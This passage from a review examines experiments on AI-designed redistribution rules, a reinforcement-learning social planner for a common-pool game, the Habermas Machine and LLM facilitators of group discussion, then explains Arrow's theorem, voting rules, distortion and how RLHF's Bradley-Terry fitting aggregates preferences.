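A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided if people were in fact evenly split between the two rules. Here it is up to about 0.06, so the win is not statistically significant by the usual threshold of 0.05. That threshold is arbitrary, and 0.06 is barely weaker evidence than 0.05, but neither is strong evidence. The p-value also does not mean that there is a 94 per cent chance that people prefer the new rule. Calculating that chance would also require knowing how plausible such a preference was before the vote.

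An earlier result gives some support to HCMD-zero's lead over the rule that shares by fraction. In the Democratic AI experiment, a similar rule won 54.5 per cent of 1,744 votes against the same rival (p < 0.001). HCMD-zero's vote share was almost identical, so its weaker p-value probably reflects fewer voters rather than a worse rule. Together, the results suggest that HCMD-zero's rule was at least roughly as popular as its rival, and perhaps slightly more so.

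The paper's abstract and the later review both claim more than this. The abstract says without qualification that people preferred the new rule. In the review, Tacchetti and colleagues write that the rule was more popular than "strong baseline social planning policies", but the paper reports an election against only one.

Balaguer and colleagues also report that the new rule won at least half of the votes at every level of inequality, including 10-2-2-2, where the earlier rule had lost. This would fit the suspicion that the earlier virtual voters exaggerated how much a few coins matter to the poorest players, but the overall result is too uncertain to support firm conclusions about individual levels of inequality. Players contributed about the same amount under both rules, and neither rule struck a better balance between total income and equality.

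### Why player models go out of date

Each change to the rule changes how people play. A head player who gives nothing has little reason to change if she still gets 17 per cent of the fund, but she may well reconsider if she gets 6.1 per cent. A virtual player that learned from the first situation has no examples of the second, so its predictions get worse just as the network starts to depend on them.

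Balaguer and colleagues measured this by testing each iteration's virtual players on the data from every other iteration. On contributions from the fourth batch of games, the second iteration's model had an error 23.3 per cent higher than the fourth's, and the third's error was 13.8 per cent higher than the fourth's. These figures support the idea that behaviour kept shifting, but they probably overstate by how much, because the fourth model had trained on that batch and was a larger network, and the third had trained on data from 51 more groups than the second.

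Collecting fresh data at every iteration keeps the models from falling far behind how people currently play. If the rule and the players instead adapt to each other continuously and learn at similar speeds, the rule always suits the way people used to play. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this problem to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way to avoid each other.

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) tried a different remedy by training the rule on the whole process of adaptation. In an inner loop, four simulated players start with random habits and adjust them in ten small steps, each to raise their own income, while the rule stays fixed. In an outer loop, the program adjusts the rule to raise the players' total income over all ten steps, then starts again with new players. It repeats this 5,000 times. The resulting rule therefore has to work for people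 while they are still learning it as well as afterwards.

The distinction matters because shares by amount already lead selfish players to give everything in the end, which produces the highest possible total, so another rule can only do better before they reach that point. In tests with 236 groups of people, the trained rule produced higher average incomes than equal shares, shares by amount, shares by fraction and a random split. The paper gives no statistical test of the difference, and so many players dropped out that the researchers had to discard 39 per cent of the responses. As in the Democratic AI recordings, the people who stayed had been reacting to random moves made by a program.

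HCMD-zero has the more serious practical drawback, because it learns by testing unfinished rules on people. In its first iteration, 73 groups played under a random rule. In the investment game such a rule costs players a few coins, but a random rule for setting taxes or allocating kidneys would do real harm, and the people harmed would not be the ones who later benefited from the improved version. Balaguer and colleagues say their method is only viable where it is safe to gather data under such rules. For real problems, they suggest excluding harmful rules in advance, for instance by training on simulated data first.

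Tacchetti and colleagues suggest starting from the rule that would be best for perfectly rational players. That should work better than a random start, but it does not guarantee safety, since the Democratic AI rule trained on rational players left real groups with less to share.

### Maximising total returns from a shared pool

A designer who can measure what people gain could maximise that directly instead of using votes. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, using a game about a shared resource that people can use up. They told players that a manager controlled a field of flowers. The field starts full, with 200 flowers. In each round, the manager offers some to each of four players, who earn money for the flowers they keep and return the rest. Returned flowers increase in number by 40 per cent and go back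 into the field. If the field empties, it can't recover and nobody earns anything more.

Suppose the manager offers everyone 50 flowers, and the players return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned flowers grow to 58.8, so the field shrinks by more than two thirds, from 200. To keep it at a constant size, the players together must return 1/1.4, or about 71 per cent, of what they receive. Starting from a full field, they can then keep about 57 flowers a round, or 14 each, for as long as the game lasts, though a player who keeps all 50 does much better for one round.

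The manager must decide what to offer next. Say that three players return 36 flowers each and the fourth returns nothing. The field now holds about 151 flowers. An *equal* rule offers everyone 38, including the player who returned nothing, so the others soon question whether to keep contributing. A *proportional* rule divides the field according to what each player returned in the last round, so the three contributors get about 50 each and the fourth gets nothing. She then has nothing to return, so she stays out for the rest of the game. Koster and colleagues call this a poverty trap.

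They tested these two rules, and a half-and-half mixture of them, against a "social planner", a neural network that decided the offers. They trained it as before, by recording 537 games, building virtual players from the recordings, and letting the planner practise with them. The planner's goal was to maximise the total number of flowers that players kept over 40 rounds. Unlike the network in Democratic AI, it had a memory of earlier rounds. They also trained a version without memory, which did almost as well.

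In the first experiment, with 40 groups under each rule, total returns under the planner were about 150 per cent higher than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The two remaining rules had even lower coefficients, around 0.1, but mostly because the field collapsed and everyone was about equally badly off. Only 5 per cent of games reached the last round under the equal rule. Under the proportional rule 60 per cent did, but none of them still had all four players. Under the planner 65 per cent did, and just over half of those still had all four.

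The researchers then studied how the planner worked and found that it divided flowers more equally when the field was full and more strictly when it was low. To confirm this, they gave it false information about the size of the field in simulated games. When they understated the size by 90 per cent, the planner behaved much like the proportional rule, and when they overstated it, the offers became more equal. When players gave too little, the planner cut them off for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer, which gave them something to contribute.

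From these observations, Koster and colleagues wrote a rule simple enough to put into words. Their *interpolating rule* mixes the equal and proportional rules according to how full the field is. If the field holds R flowers, player i is offered

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (i's share of the last round's returns), where w = (R/200)²².

They tried about a hundred exponents on the virtual players and chose 22 because it gave the highest returns. This large exponent makes the rule almost purely proportional until the field is nearly full. A player who returned nothing in the last round gets less than a tenth of a flower when the field holds 150, about 4 flowers when it holds 180, and about 15 when it holds 190. The delay is important because excluded players who are let back in sooner are offered too little to take a proper part in the game.

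| Experiment | Rules (groups per rule) | Highest total returns | Rule that players rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner, equal, mixed, proportional (40) | Planner | No ratings |
| 2 | Planner, interpolating, proportional (40) | Planner and interpolating, with no significant difference | Interpolating |
| 3 | Retrained planner, interpolating (80) | Retrained planner, by a small margin | Interpolating |
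| 4 | Retrained planner, proportional (40) | Retrained planner | No ratings |

The 150 per cent advantage in the first experiment therefore depended as much on the rival rules as on the planner. The first planner had no detectable advantage over the interpolating rule. The researchers retrained it on 990 games, and the new version earned players slightly more (p below 0.05) but distributed the money less equally. However, nobody had thought of the interpolating rule until the planner's behaviour suggested it. Koster and colleagues suggest that distilling simple rules in this way could let machine learning inform human policymakers without replacing them.

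The fourth experiment tested whether the planner's success depended on players being inexperienced. Groups played three games in a row, either under the retrained planner or under the proportional rule. This time the researchers told players under the proportional rule that they could preserve the field if everyone kept 29 per cent of each offer. Returns under that rule still fell from the first game to the third, while returns under the planner rose. Players evidently found it hard to coordinate even when they knew what the group needed to do.

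### Why players preferred the simpler rule

Koster and colleagues report that players "unequivocally preferred" the interpolating rule to the planner, and rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. But no player chose between the two, because each met only one manager. Players then marked how far they agreed with eight statements about that manager on a five-point scale, including that they would like to play with it again, and the researchers compared the two groups' average answers. In the voting experiments, each person had played under both rules, and the vote decided which one they got next. A vote like that is stronger evidence of preference than an opinion about a single manager that has no consequences for the player.

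The two sets of players had also read different instructions before the game. Those under the interpolating rule read that their manager would tend to give flowers to everyone when the field was full, and would favour those who had returned the most when there were few flowers. Those under the planner read only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible. Koster and colleagues write that they made the planner's message "intentionally less informative".

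Players may well have found the interpolating rule easier to understand because it had just been explained to them. The explanation could also have affected the other ratings. A player whose manager suddenly offers her nothing may accept it if she knows that the field is low and that she returned less than the others. If she knows only that the manager wants everyone to earn as much as possible, the same offer looks like a mistake or a broken promise. Koster and colleagues had pointed out in their paper on Democratic AI that people sometimes behave differently when a mechanism is described to them than when they learn it from experience.

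The instructions are probably not the full explanation, because the two managers did behave differently, and inequality was lower under the interpolating rule in both experiments. The instructions could also have caused this difference if players who understood the rule played differently, but the simulations are evidence against that. The virtual players in the second experiment were trained on games that included neither such explanations nor the interpolating rule, yet they predicted the rule's results with real people well.

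*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, reports that the planner also cut off players who had just returned a sizeable amount. The interpolating rule can't do this, because it bases most of each offer on what the player returned in the previous round, unless the field is nearly full, in which case everyone gets something. Players who had done their part and got nothing for it had good reason to call the planner unfair, whatever they had read beforehand.

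Self-interest may also explain the preference, and more simply than fairness does. If the retrained planner's extra returns went mainly to a few players, most players could have preferred the interpolating rule because they earned more under it. For example, suppose one rule earns four players 160, 80, 80 and 80 coins, and another earns them 90 each. The first has the higher total, 400 against 360, but three of the four players are better off under the second.

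The ratings can't separate these explanations. A better test would have given some players a fuller description of the planner, or left the interpolating rule unexplained for others. The first would have been easy, since the text about full and empty fields was also a fair summary of the planner. But the flaw in the instructions also reflects a real difference between the two mechanisms, because a short description can be complete for the interpolating rule but not for the planner. People who live under a rule may reasonably care about that difference.

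### Votes and measured welfare as goals

Both lines of work suggest that the most popular rule is not always the one with the highest returns. In the investment game, sharing by amount gives selfish players the highest possible total, but it lost to the first vote-trained rule by about 61 votes to 39. In the common-pool game, the retrained planner earned players more than the interpolating rule but got lower ratings.

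Neither result shows which goal a designer should choose. Koster and colleagues did not train a planner on votes in the common-pool game or hold a vote between the rules they had, so it is unknown whether voters there would have picked the interpolating rule, or whether training on votes would have found a similar one. Maximising returns did at least produce a principle that the planner's designers could use. Researchers could use measured returns to search for good rules and then have people vote on those that do about equally well, but nobody in these experiments tried this.

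Measured returns also involve a value judgment, because adding up everyone's coins is itself a welfare function that ignores who gets them. In further simulations, Koster and colleagues trained planners that also lost points for inequality. The heavier the penalty, the more equal the result and the lower the total. The original planner therefore left more inequality than the interpolating rule because its designers had not trained it to reduce inequality, not because it had failed to discover how. To train it to do so, they would have had to decide how many coins a given amount of equality was worth.

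Votes can be a poor guide to what benefits people, because voters may misjudge how a rule will affect them. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which a majority voted against policies that would have made them better off. These policies imposed a direct cost but removed a social dilemma, in which each person does best by letting the others contribute. Voters noticed the cost but underestimated how much other people's behaviour would improve. They also supported policies that paid a direct benefit but created a dilemma that left everyone worse off.

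The form of a policy can matter a great deal to such voters. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, let people choose between an inefficient status quo and one of several reforms that would have improved welfare. A tax on the harmful behaviour won 27.5 per cent support. Adding "priority incentives", which are designed to attract even voters who misjudge how others will respond, raised support to 41.7 per cent. A reform that used only priority incentives won 70 per cent. Most of the difference came from the voters with mistaken beliefs. A mechanism that learns from such votes could learn to appeal to people who misunderstand it.

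HCMD-zero and Democratic AI offer some protection against this, because people vote only after playing under the rules and seeing how others respond. But how long they play limits that protection. In the common-pool game, returns under the retrained planner were still rising in the third consecutive game, while the players who rated it had played only one. Some of them may have given a low rating to a planner that would have served them better with time. Others may have understood it well and disliked being cut off. A designer would be justified in overruling only the first group's ratings, but can't tell from a low rating alone which group a player belongs to.

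## Experiments with AI mediators of group discussion

A designer can learn more from a written explanation than from a vote or a rating, and language models have made it possible to build mediating systems that work from what people write. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement by reasoning together. For a given political question, the machine writes a short statement that a group of people with different views should be able to endorse, and it does not divide any money.

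### From private opinions to a group statement

A group of about five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately writes a short opinion, 65 words on average. A language model uses these opinions to write 16 drafts of a group statement. A smaller model, the reward model, predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the drafts. An *aggregation rule*, a method for combining many people's preferences into one decision, picks the winning draft from the predicted rankings.

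The machine runs this simulated election several times to produce several statements. The members then rank these themselves, and the same aggregation rule picks a winner. Each member writes a private criticism of the winning statement, and the machine drafts revised versions that take the criticisms into account. The members rank the revisions, then choose between the first winner and the winning revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

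Both models learned from earlier rounds with 2,473 people. The drafting model trained on statements that participants had rated highly, and the reward model trained on participants' rankings, which the researchers split into pairwise comparisons and fitted with the usual formula. The reward model's predictions replace members' votes during the discussion, so members don't have to read dozens of drafts. In the investment game, by contrast, virtual players replaced people only while the rule was being trained.

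The aggregation rule is the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. Suppose Priya, Tom and Ewa are discussing the voting age, and the machine has written three drafts. One is for lowering the age to 16, one is for keeping it at 18, and one is for trying 16 in local elections only.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Lower | Trial | Keep |
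| Tom | Keep | Trial | Lower |
| Ewa | Trial | Lower | Keep |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie, but the trial wins both of its head-to-head contests two to one. Tom and Ewa prefer it to lowering the age, and Priya and Ewa prefer it to keeping the age. Under the Schulze method, a draft that beats every other draft head-to-head always wins. Sometimes no draft beats all the others, because the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. The method then compares chains of wins and rates each chain by its narrowest win.

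The Schulze method also handles near-duplicates, which a language model easily produces. If two members favour a trial but prefer different wordings of it, counting only first choices would split their support and leave each wording tied with the third member's favourite. Under the Schulze method, both wordings beat that favourite by two to one, so one of them wins.

### Results in the United Kingdom

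To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and the comparison did not include the criticism stage. Tessler and colleagues consider the machine's speed more important, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

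The criticism stage improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, totalling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of choices. They might have preferred it just because they had worked on it, so another 245 participants wrote criticisms and then ranked revised statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received their criticisms. They ranked that version's statements higher.

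Members' own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue. In a group of five split three to two, one person joining the majority would raise the score from 20 to 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one such change of mind in every five discussions. It did not change in a comparison group of 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Agreement also rose in rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, which suggests that the increase was due more to mediation itself than to the use of a machine.

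Agreement could rise on average because the mediator favours the majority. The researchers checked this by converting each text into numbers that show where it falls between agreeing and disagreeing. Minority members made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions carried 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Opinion still drifted towards the majority, which grew in about 30 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

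Most participants came from a crowdsourcing website. For a stricter test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, an organisation that runs citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They discussed nine questions in three weekly sessions. They endorsed the statements about as strongly as earlier participants had, and agreement rose again. On some questions, separate groups shifted their views in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

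A shared shift like this could mean that good arguments persuaded people, or that the AI's statements favored the same side in every group. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the side the statements favored and the direction in which groups moved. The test was too small to exclude a slight effect. The sessions also had no expert testimony, which a real citizens' assembly would normally include.

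### Predicted rankings as votes

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, set out what would make such a mediator fair. They compare the process to an election, which can go wrong when votes are cast or when they are counted. Predicting a member's ranking corresponds to casting her vote, and applying the aggregation rule corresponds to counting the votes.

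The case for the counting part is fairly strong. An earlier version of the machine predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft and combined the scores in a welfare function. That requires a common unit of welfare, and it rewards members who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems, but they ignore how strongly people feel. The rule is also public and adjustable, so a group could decide to give minorities more weight. (No aggregation rule has every property one might want, and members can still misstate their opinions.)

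The voting part is harder to defend, because an error in a prediction acts like a miscounted vote. Suppose Tom writes that he dislikes half-measures, and the reward model wrongly infers that he would rather lower the voting age outright than hold a trial. The model is still right that his first choice is to keep the current age, and has only swapped the other two options. But lowering the age now beats the trial by two to one, with Priya's vote and Tom's predicted vote, and it also beats keeping the age by two to one. The group gets the draft that Tom likes least, even though the predicted votes were counted correctly.

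In the experiments, members could correct some of these errors when they ranked the statements themselves. But they could choose only among statements that had survived the simulated election, and Tom would never learn that a draft he preferred had lost because of a vote in his name. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, contrast this with older platforms such as Polis, where participants vote on one another's statements and the software starts from those votes. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the results should guide public debate but not bind anyone. Tessler and colleagues also describe the machine's statements as proposals.

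Prediction errors that keep falling on the same people are worse than random ones, which would hurt everyone about equally over many discussions. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) provides related evidence by comparing the answers that various reward models favoured in opinion surveys with those of different demographic groups. The models matched some groups better than others, and the order of the groups was much the same across models, so switching models might not help. None of this measures the Habermas Machine's own errors. Its good results with a representative sample suggest it works well for the average member, but could hide poor predictions for a small group.

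The 2026 paper suggests showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and asking a member for more detail when the model's prediction for her is uncertain. The first idea seems especially promising because Tom could spot the mistake in a moment, but it would require members to do some of the reading that the predictions were meant to spare them.

Accuracy will matter more if the groups grow. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, with the machine finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, but a view left out at the first level has little chance of returning later. Summarising everyone at once is also risky. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that every language model given 1,000 opinions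 to summarise represented minority opinions less well than the rest.

### Endorsement and benefit

In the investment game, people voted after a rule had paid them, so their votes carried some information about what they had gained. But nobody gains or loses anything by endorsing a paragraph about the retirement age. The machine learns from whether people agree with a text, and they can agree with one that recommends a policy that would harm them.

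Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine looks for common ground, meaning claims that people accept for the purposes of a discussion and that serve as a starting point for later decisions. A statement can also record where the group agrees and where it disagrees. This defence is reasonable, but it makes endorsement harder to interpret, because a member may endorse a statement she disagrees with if she thinks it describes the group fairly. Tessler and colleagues also concede that maximising endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. The simulated election cannot prevent this, because it always ranks some draft first, even when everyone dislikes all the drafts.

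People may also endorse a statement because they trust its source. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who researches the ethics of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who see a machine as neutral may examine its statements less critically. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a similar concern in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, participants' trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method.

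Two trials from 2026 show that participants can approve of AI facilitation without benefiting from it. Both tested facilitators that join a live chat, so neither replicates the Habermas Machine. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to split a real $7,200 among charities. Facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, but participants preferred it to having no facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although speaking turns were no more evenly spread than without it. Groups without a facilitator already agreed closely after talking for five minutes, which left little room for improvement.

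The other trial left far more room for improvement. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the other two lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. The LLM facilitator did not know the answer. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups chose correctly. When it wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 did, and the result was the same in the 46 groups where it wrote to each member privately.

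This is better evidence of benefit than any endorsement rating, because the task had a right answer and a bonus for choosing it. The size of the benefit is uncertain. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and facilitated groups were also much more often unanimous, so some of the gain may have come from persuading a last dissenter. Political questions rarely have a known right answer, but they often involve facts that only some participants know, and a facilitator could plausibly help in those cases.

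### Who writes the options

The Habermas Machine writes the statements that group members rank and criticise. The researchers prevented exact repeats but did nothing else to make the drafts represent a range of views. If none of the 16 drafts mentions a trial in local elections, for example, the machine cannot select one that does, however accurate its predictions or fair its count. Members' criticisms are the main remedy, because someone can ask for the missing option.

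In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández extends the objection to the questions. A language model generated them from examples written by the researchers, who then removed any questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. He argues that a democratic community should set its own agenda, including topics that the designers would rather avoid. He acknowledges that participants could choose the questions without any change to the machine, so the objection applies more to the experiment than to the method.

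The influence of wording is harder to remove. In the charity trial, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one type of facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with another. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of charities they checked. Based on the transcripts, they suspect that the facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent by repeatedly restating the splits that members had proposed. Nobody had instructed the facilitators to favour a charity, and the measure of consensus did not reflect the change in allocations.

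### People who never address each other

Members of a Habermas Machine group write to the machine and never to one another. Sætra doubts that this counts as deliberation, because friction between people is how they come to understand and respect each other's values, and the study did not measure trust or mutual respect. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine treats preferences as something to collect and satisfy, whereas deliberation is meant to let people defend and revise them in front of others. Habermas himself said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), which cites the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

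Some evidence counts against the strongest form of this complaint. Participants did revise their views, and in surveys they often reported learning about other positions and almost never reported unwelcome pressure. Tessler and colleagues add that privacy lets people write what they think without worrying how others will judge them, and that face-to-face meetings exclude nearly everyone a policy affects.

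Still, the experiments did not compare the AI mediator with a conversation among participants. Participants without a mediator read and rated each other's opinions but could not reply, so their failure to converge is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had talked in person. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that trust and empathy may be missing from their procedure, and that a policy with broad support on paper may fail in practice if the people who must carry it out do not trust each other.

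## Theory of combining votes and comparisons

Democratic AI counted votes by simple majority, the Habermas Machine combines predicted rankings by the Schulze method, and RLHF turns people's comparisons into scores. The choice of rule matters because two sensible rules can pick different winners from the same opinions. Suppose three people rank option A first, B second and C last, and two others rank B first, C second and A last. In a majority vote between A and B, A wins three to two. The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so B wins with seven points to A's six.

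B wins only because C is an option. If C drops out, A beats B by three to two, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved that flaws of this sort are unavoidable. His theorem covers rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and return a ranking for the group. The group's ranking must be consistent, so if it places A above B and B above C, it must also place A above C. With at least three options and a finite number of voters (two or more), no rule meets all four of these conditions:

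- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule returns a group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Pareto.* If every voter ranks A above B, the group ranking does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Whether the group ranks A above B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B, and not on where anyone places C.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no single voter whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's, whatever the others think.

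Practical rules escape the theorem by giving something up.

| Rule | How it decides | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Ranks A above B if more voters prefer A | A consistent ranking, since majorities can form a cycle |
| Borda count | Adds up points for each voter's placings | Independence |
| Copeland's rule | Gives an option one point for each rival it beats by majority and half a point for each tie | Independence |
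| Schulze method | Compares chains of majority wins | Independence |
| Majority vote along a line | Assumes that each voter has a favourite, such as a tax rate, and likes options less as they move away from it in either direction | Unrestricted domain |
| Unanimity | Ranks A above B only if everyone does | A complete ranking |
| Random dictatorship | Draws one voter by lot and follows her ranking | A fixed result |
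| Adding up utilities | Picks the highest total | Reliance on rankings alone |

The theorem does not apply when there are only two options, and majority rule then meets all the conditions. Each election in the Democratic AI experiment offered just two redistribution rules, so the theorem did not apply to any single vote. But training compares a huge number of rules, two at a time, and the results are not guaranteed to form a consistent order.

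Giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives is more serious for a system that writes its own options than for an election with a fixed ballot. A language model can produce any number of drafts, and under the Borda count, adding a draft that nobody wants can change which of the good ones wins. The Schulze method and Copeland's rule reduce this problem because a draft that beats every other draft head-to-head (a *Condorcet winner*) still wins.

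However, finding a Condorcet winner can take many more questions. In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, Shah and Yu (2026) studied programs that ask voters to reveal their rankings one place at a time, starting from the top. They compared the number of questions a program asks with the smallest number that would have settled the result in hindsight. For every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the number of options. For the Borda count, they found a method that keeps the ratio to roughly the square root of the number of options. On a platform with 10,000 proposed statements, the two ratios would differ by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants.

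### A voting cycle over 12 coins

Three players have 12 coins to divide and vote on three ways of doing it.

| Split | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 7 |

B beats A by two votes to one, because players 2 and 3 both get more. C beats B with the votes of players 1 and 3. A then beats C with the votes of players 1 and 2, so the majorities form a cycle. Each new majority takes seven coins from one player and shares them between the other two. No other split is safe either, because somebody always has coins that the other two can vote to take, and even an equal split of four coins each loses to A.

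Suppose a program learns to divide the coins by competing against its own previous version. It moves from A to B, then to C, then back to A. It wins every election by two to one, which looks like steady progress, but it ends up where it started. This is why the newest version of HCMD-zero, which trained against a copy of itself, also competed against all the older versions.

They found no cycle, and the incentives in the investment game are a likely reason. In the 12-coin game, two players can take coins from the third without losing anything themselves. In the investment game, neglecting the head player soon hurts the tail players too, as Koster and colleagues found with the rule they trained on rational players. The networks also ignored which seat a player occupied, so they could not favour tail players 1 and 2 in one version and tail players 2 and 3 in the next. This prevented the shifting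 alliances that drive the 12-coin cycle.

The simulated tournament that preceded Democratic AI's training supports the same conclusion. Koster and colleagues entered 100 rules from their two-setting family, and shares by fraction was the only Nash equilibrium, so a designer who expected a rival to enter it could do no better than to enter it too. This excludes a cycle among the top rules, though not among the losing ones. The result applies only to that family, and the learned rule, which lay outside it, later beat shares by fraction.

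Voters' mistakes weaken cycles as well. Suppose the three players vote by the usual formula for pairwise comparisons, with β measured per coin. At β = 1, B gets 62.5 per cent of the votes against A on average. At β = 0.1 it gets only 50.1 per cent, because the player who would lose seven coins votes more predictably than the players who would gain two and five. Unreliable votes therefore carry some information about how much each person has at stake, which perfectly reliable votes do not.

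### What votes leave out

A proposal that gives 51 people one coin each and costs 49 others ten coins each would pass by 51 votes to 49 and leave the group 439 coins worse off. If the 49 instead paid each of the 51 two coins to vote against it, they would spend just over two coins each, and everyone would be better off than under the proposal. A yes-or-no vote gives them no way to make that offer.

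If these people instead make mistakes according to the formula, the proposal wins a majority on average only when β is above about 3.9. At that level, people who stand to gain a single coin vote for it 98 per cent of the time. If they vote less reliably than that, the proposal usually fails, as it should.

*Distortion* measures such losses. It is the best achievable total welfare divided by the welfare a rule achieves, in the worst case consistent with the information the rule uses. A distortion of 1 means no welfare is lost. In the example, if each person's worse option counts as 0, passing the proposal yields 51 and rejecting it yields 490, a ratio of 9.6. The ratio grows without limit as the stakes of the 49 opponents rise, so majority rule has infinite distortion unless something restricts how far stakes can differ.

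One such restriction gives a simple bound. Let each of n people have one point to divide between two options, according to how much each option is worth to her. Everyone who votes for the winner gives it at least half a point, and at least half of the people vote for it, so its total is at least n/4. That leaves at most 3n/4 for the loser, and the distortion is therefore at most

(3n/4) / (n/4) = 3.

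The worst case comes close to this limit. If 51 people barely prefer the winner and 49 give their whole point to the loser, the winner's total is about 25.5 and the loser's is about 74.5. The bound holds only if everyone gets the same single point, which is a decision about how to compare people's welfare that can't be learned from the votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, cite earlier results that distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, even under the best rules, including those that use lotteries.

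### Pooling people with different preferences

The usual formula for pairwise comparisons is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, and the further one answer's score is above another's, the more likely people are to pick it. A developer fits the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This works well for one person with stable preferences.

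RLHF normally fits one set of scores to everybody's choices, and those scores may not match anyone's preferences or even the average of them. Gölz and colleagues describe them as the scores of a "mythical user". Suppose that β is 1, and that 60 people out of 100 prefer answer X to answer Y by two units while the other 40 prefer Y by eight. On average, people prefer Y by two units. But the 60 pick X 88 per cent of the time and the 40 pick Y nearly every time, so X wins about 53 per cent of all comparisons, and the fitted model scores X 0.11 units above Y. The model underweights strong preferences because a probability cannot rise above 100 per cent.

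The scores also depend on which answers people compared. Gölz and colleagues draw on an earlier finding that Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by the share of their comparisons they win, which amounts to a Borda count. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives an example with three equal groups whose preferences form a cycle. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the data include no comparisons of A with C, the model ranks A first and C last. It then predicts that A would beat C 80 per cent of the time, when A would lose by two to one. Leaving out a different pair would put a different answer first.

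Like RLHF, other machine learning methods contain a hidden aggregation rule. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) argue that in machine learning generally, the function a developer trains a system to minimise acts as a voting rule.

Which voting rule RLHF amounts to depends on what happens after the fitting. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe each answer by a list of features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. A model's *impact* is the average amount of each feature that its choices deliver, compared with choosing at random. Multiplying these amounts by a person's weights and adding them up gives her welfare. In these terms, a model fitted to pooled comparisons does exactly as much for each person as a system that answers every request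 by picking a random labeller and copying her choice. (This holds if the requests people make resemble those in the training data.)

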